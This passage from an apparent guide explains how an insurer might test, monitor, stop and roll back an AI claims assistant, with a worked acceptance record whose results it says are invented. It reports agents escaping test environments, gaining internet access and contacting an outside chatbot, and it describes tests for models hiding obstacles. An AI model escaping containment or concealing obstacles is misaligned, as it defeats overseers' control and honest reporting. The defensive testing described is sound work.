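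In a staged rollout, the new version first serves a small share of customers. This limits the damage from a serious fault but detects rare ones poorly. If the insurer has 10,000 conversations about claims a month and gives 5% of them to the new version, the new version handles about 117 in the first week. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 69% chance of occurring at least once among them, and a fault that affects 0.1% has an 11% chance, but either is detected only if someone notices it.

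Monitoring extends testing to live traffic, but an alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

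OpenAI's monitoring worked better on 20 September, when a configuration error let an agent in training send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. At the insurer's volume, a delay of two and a half hours would affect about 35 claims conversations. The insurer should decide beforehand who may switch the assistant off at night, and that person should not need to find a manager first. Gibson notes that OpenAI's response to the July attack also included clearer rules on who can stop a run.

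Rollback restores the previous configuration, which means the old prompt as well as the old model, since the insurer will have adjusted the prompt to suit the new model. In the GPT-4o case, the full rollback took OpenAI about a day. If the developer has already retired the old version, the insurer needs another fallback, such as fixed texts and enough staff to answer the phones. Rollback also can't recover refunds that the assistant has paid or withdraw promises that customers have acted on.

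### What the developer has already checked

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides work on a model into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It tests the isolation by having teams of its own models try to break out.

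Before employees may use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that some of these tests replay recorded sessions of Codex, the company's coding tool. Before public release, OpenAI runs broader safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. The reviews can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

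The insurer can follow this order on a small scale. Its staff could use the assistant to draft replies for a month, checking each draft before sending it, and the insurer could review their corrections before any customer talks to the assistant directly. This trial would not fully show how the assistant behaves with customers, who are less patient than staff and some of whom want money from the insurer.

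The published results of the developer's checks cover different risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses its assessments on systemic risks, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, AI self-improvement and "blocker deception". The blocker deception tests do matter at a refund desk, because they check whether a model hides the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task.

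| Subject | What the developer's checks cover | What the insurer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Capability tests, classifiers and outside testing | Little, unless the product serves such fields |
| Staying within permitted limits | Simulated work and internal coding tasks | Refund tasks with the insurer's tools and approval desk |
| Honest reports | Whether the model hides obstacles | Whether messages to customers match the payment log |
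| Following instructions | The developer's own rules for the model | The five requirements under the insurer's prompt |
| Changes after release | New model versions | Every edit to the prompt, tools or software |

Outside assessors don't fill the gaps in the right-hand column. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement that the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. The post also argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

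Some industries require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. If the developer can't yet make a safety case for its own training runs, the insurer can't expect one from it for an assistant it has never seen.

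### The insurer's acceptance record

The record below shows how the insurer's first attempt might turn out. The results are invented, and the bounds are calculated from them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Website assistant for home and travel policies |
| Model | Dated version, pinned; reasoning on; developer's recommended sampling settings |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text attached |
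| Tools | Policy lookup (reading only); refunds up to 100 euros per customer in 30 days |
| Ordinary cases | Emails and phone notes from the past year, one per customer, unseen by the prompt's authors |
| Costly cases | Emergencies, pasted policy wording, hidden instructions, refunds that cannot succeed |
| Grading | Program for reading level; two trained people for promises and missing conditions; tool log for refunds |
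| Person who can stop the assistant | Duty manager, at any hour |

| Requirement | Highest failure rate allowed | Trials | Failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses only the insurer's products | 2% | 500 | 3 | 1.5% | Pass |
| Claims questions get the fixed text | 1% | 1,500 | 5 | 0.8% | Pass |
| No promise if a question misses the fixed text | 1% | 368 | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
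| Plain and complete replies to short questions | 5% | 400 | 5 | 2.6% | Pass |
| Plain and complete replies to pasted policy wording | 5% | 400 | 11 | 4.5% | Pass |
| Plain and complete replies to complaints | 5% | 400 | 7 | 3.3% | Pass |
| Complaints reach a person | 1% | 628 | 6 | 1.9% | Fail |
| No action outside the scope when a refund cannot succeed | 1% | 299 | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Payment system rejects refunds above the limit | None | 24 boundary cases | 0 | Not a random sample | Pass |

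The two lines on claims questions use 97.5% bounds, and the others are 95% bounds. The assistant must pass every line, so one that exceeds the limit on any sampled requirement has at most a 5% chance of release, if the trials are independent and the grading is correct. The last line needs no interval because the payment system applies a fixed rule. The 24 cases test amounts just below and above 100 euros, several small refunds in a row, and expired approval codes.

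The insurer decides not to release the assistant because it had allowed two failures on complaints and found six, an observed failure rate of just under 1%. Four of the six were polite complaints that the assistant had labelled "other". The insurer will now send doubtful messages to staff as well, which changes both the prompt and the labels. It therefore has to test the other lines again with new cases, and the complaints line on 628 unused messages.
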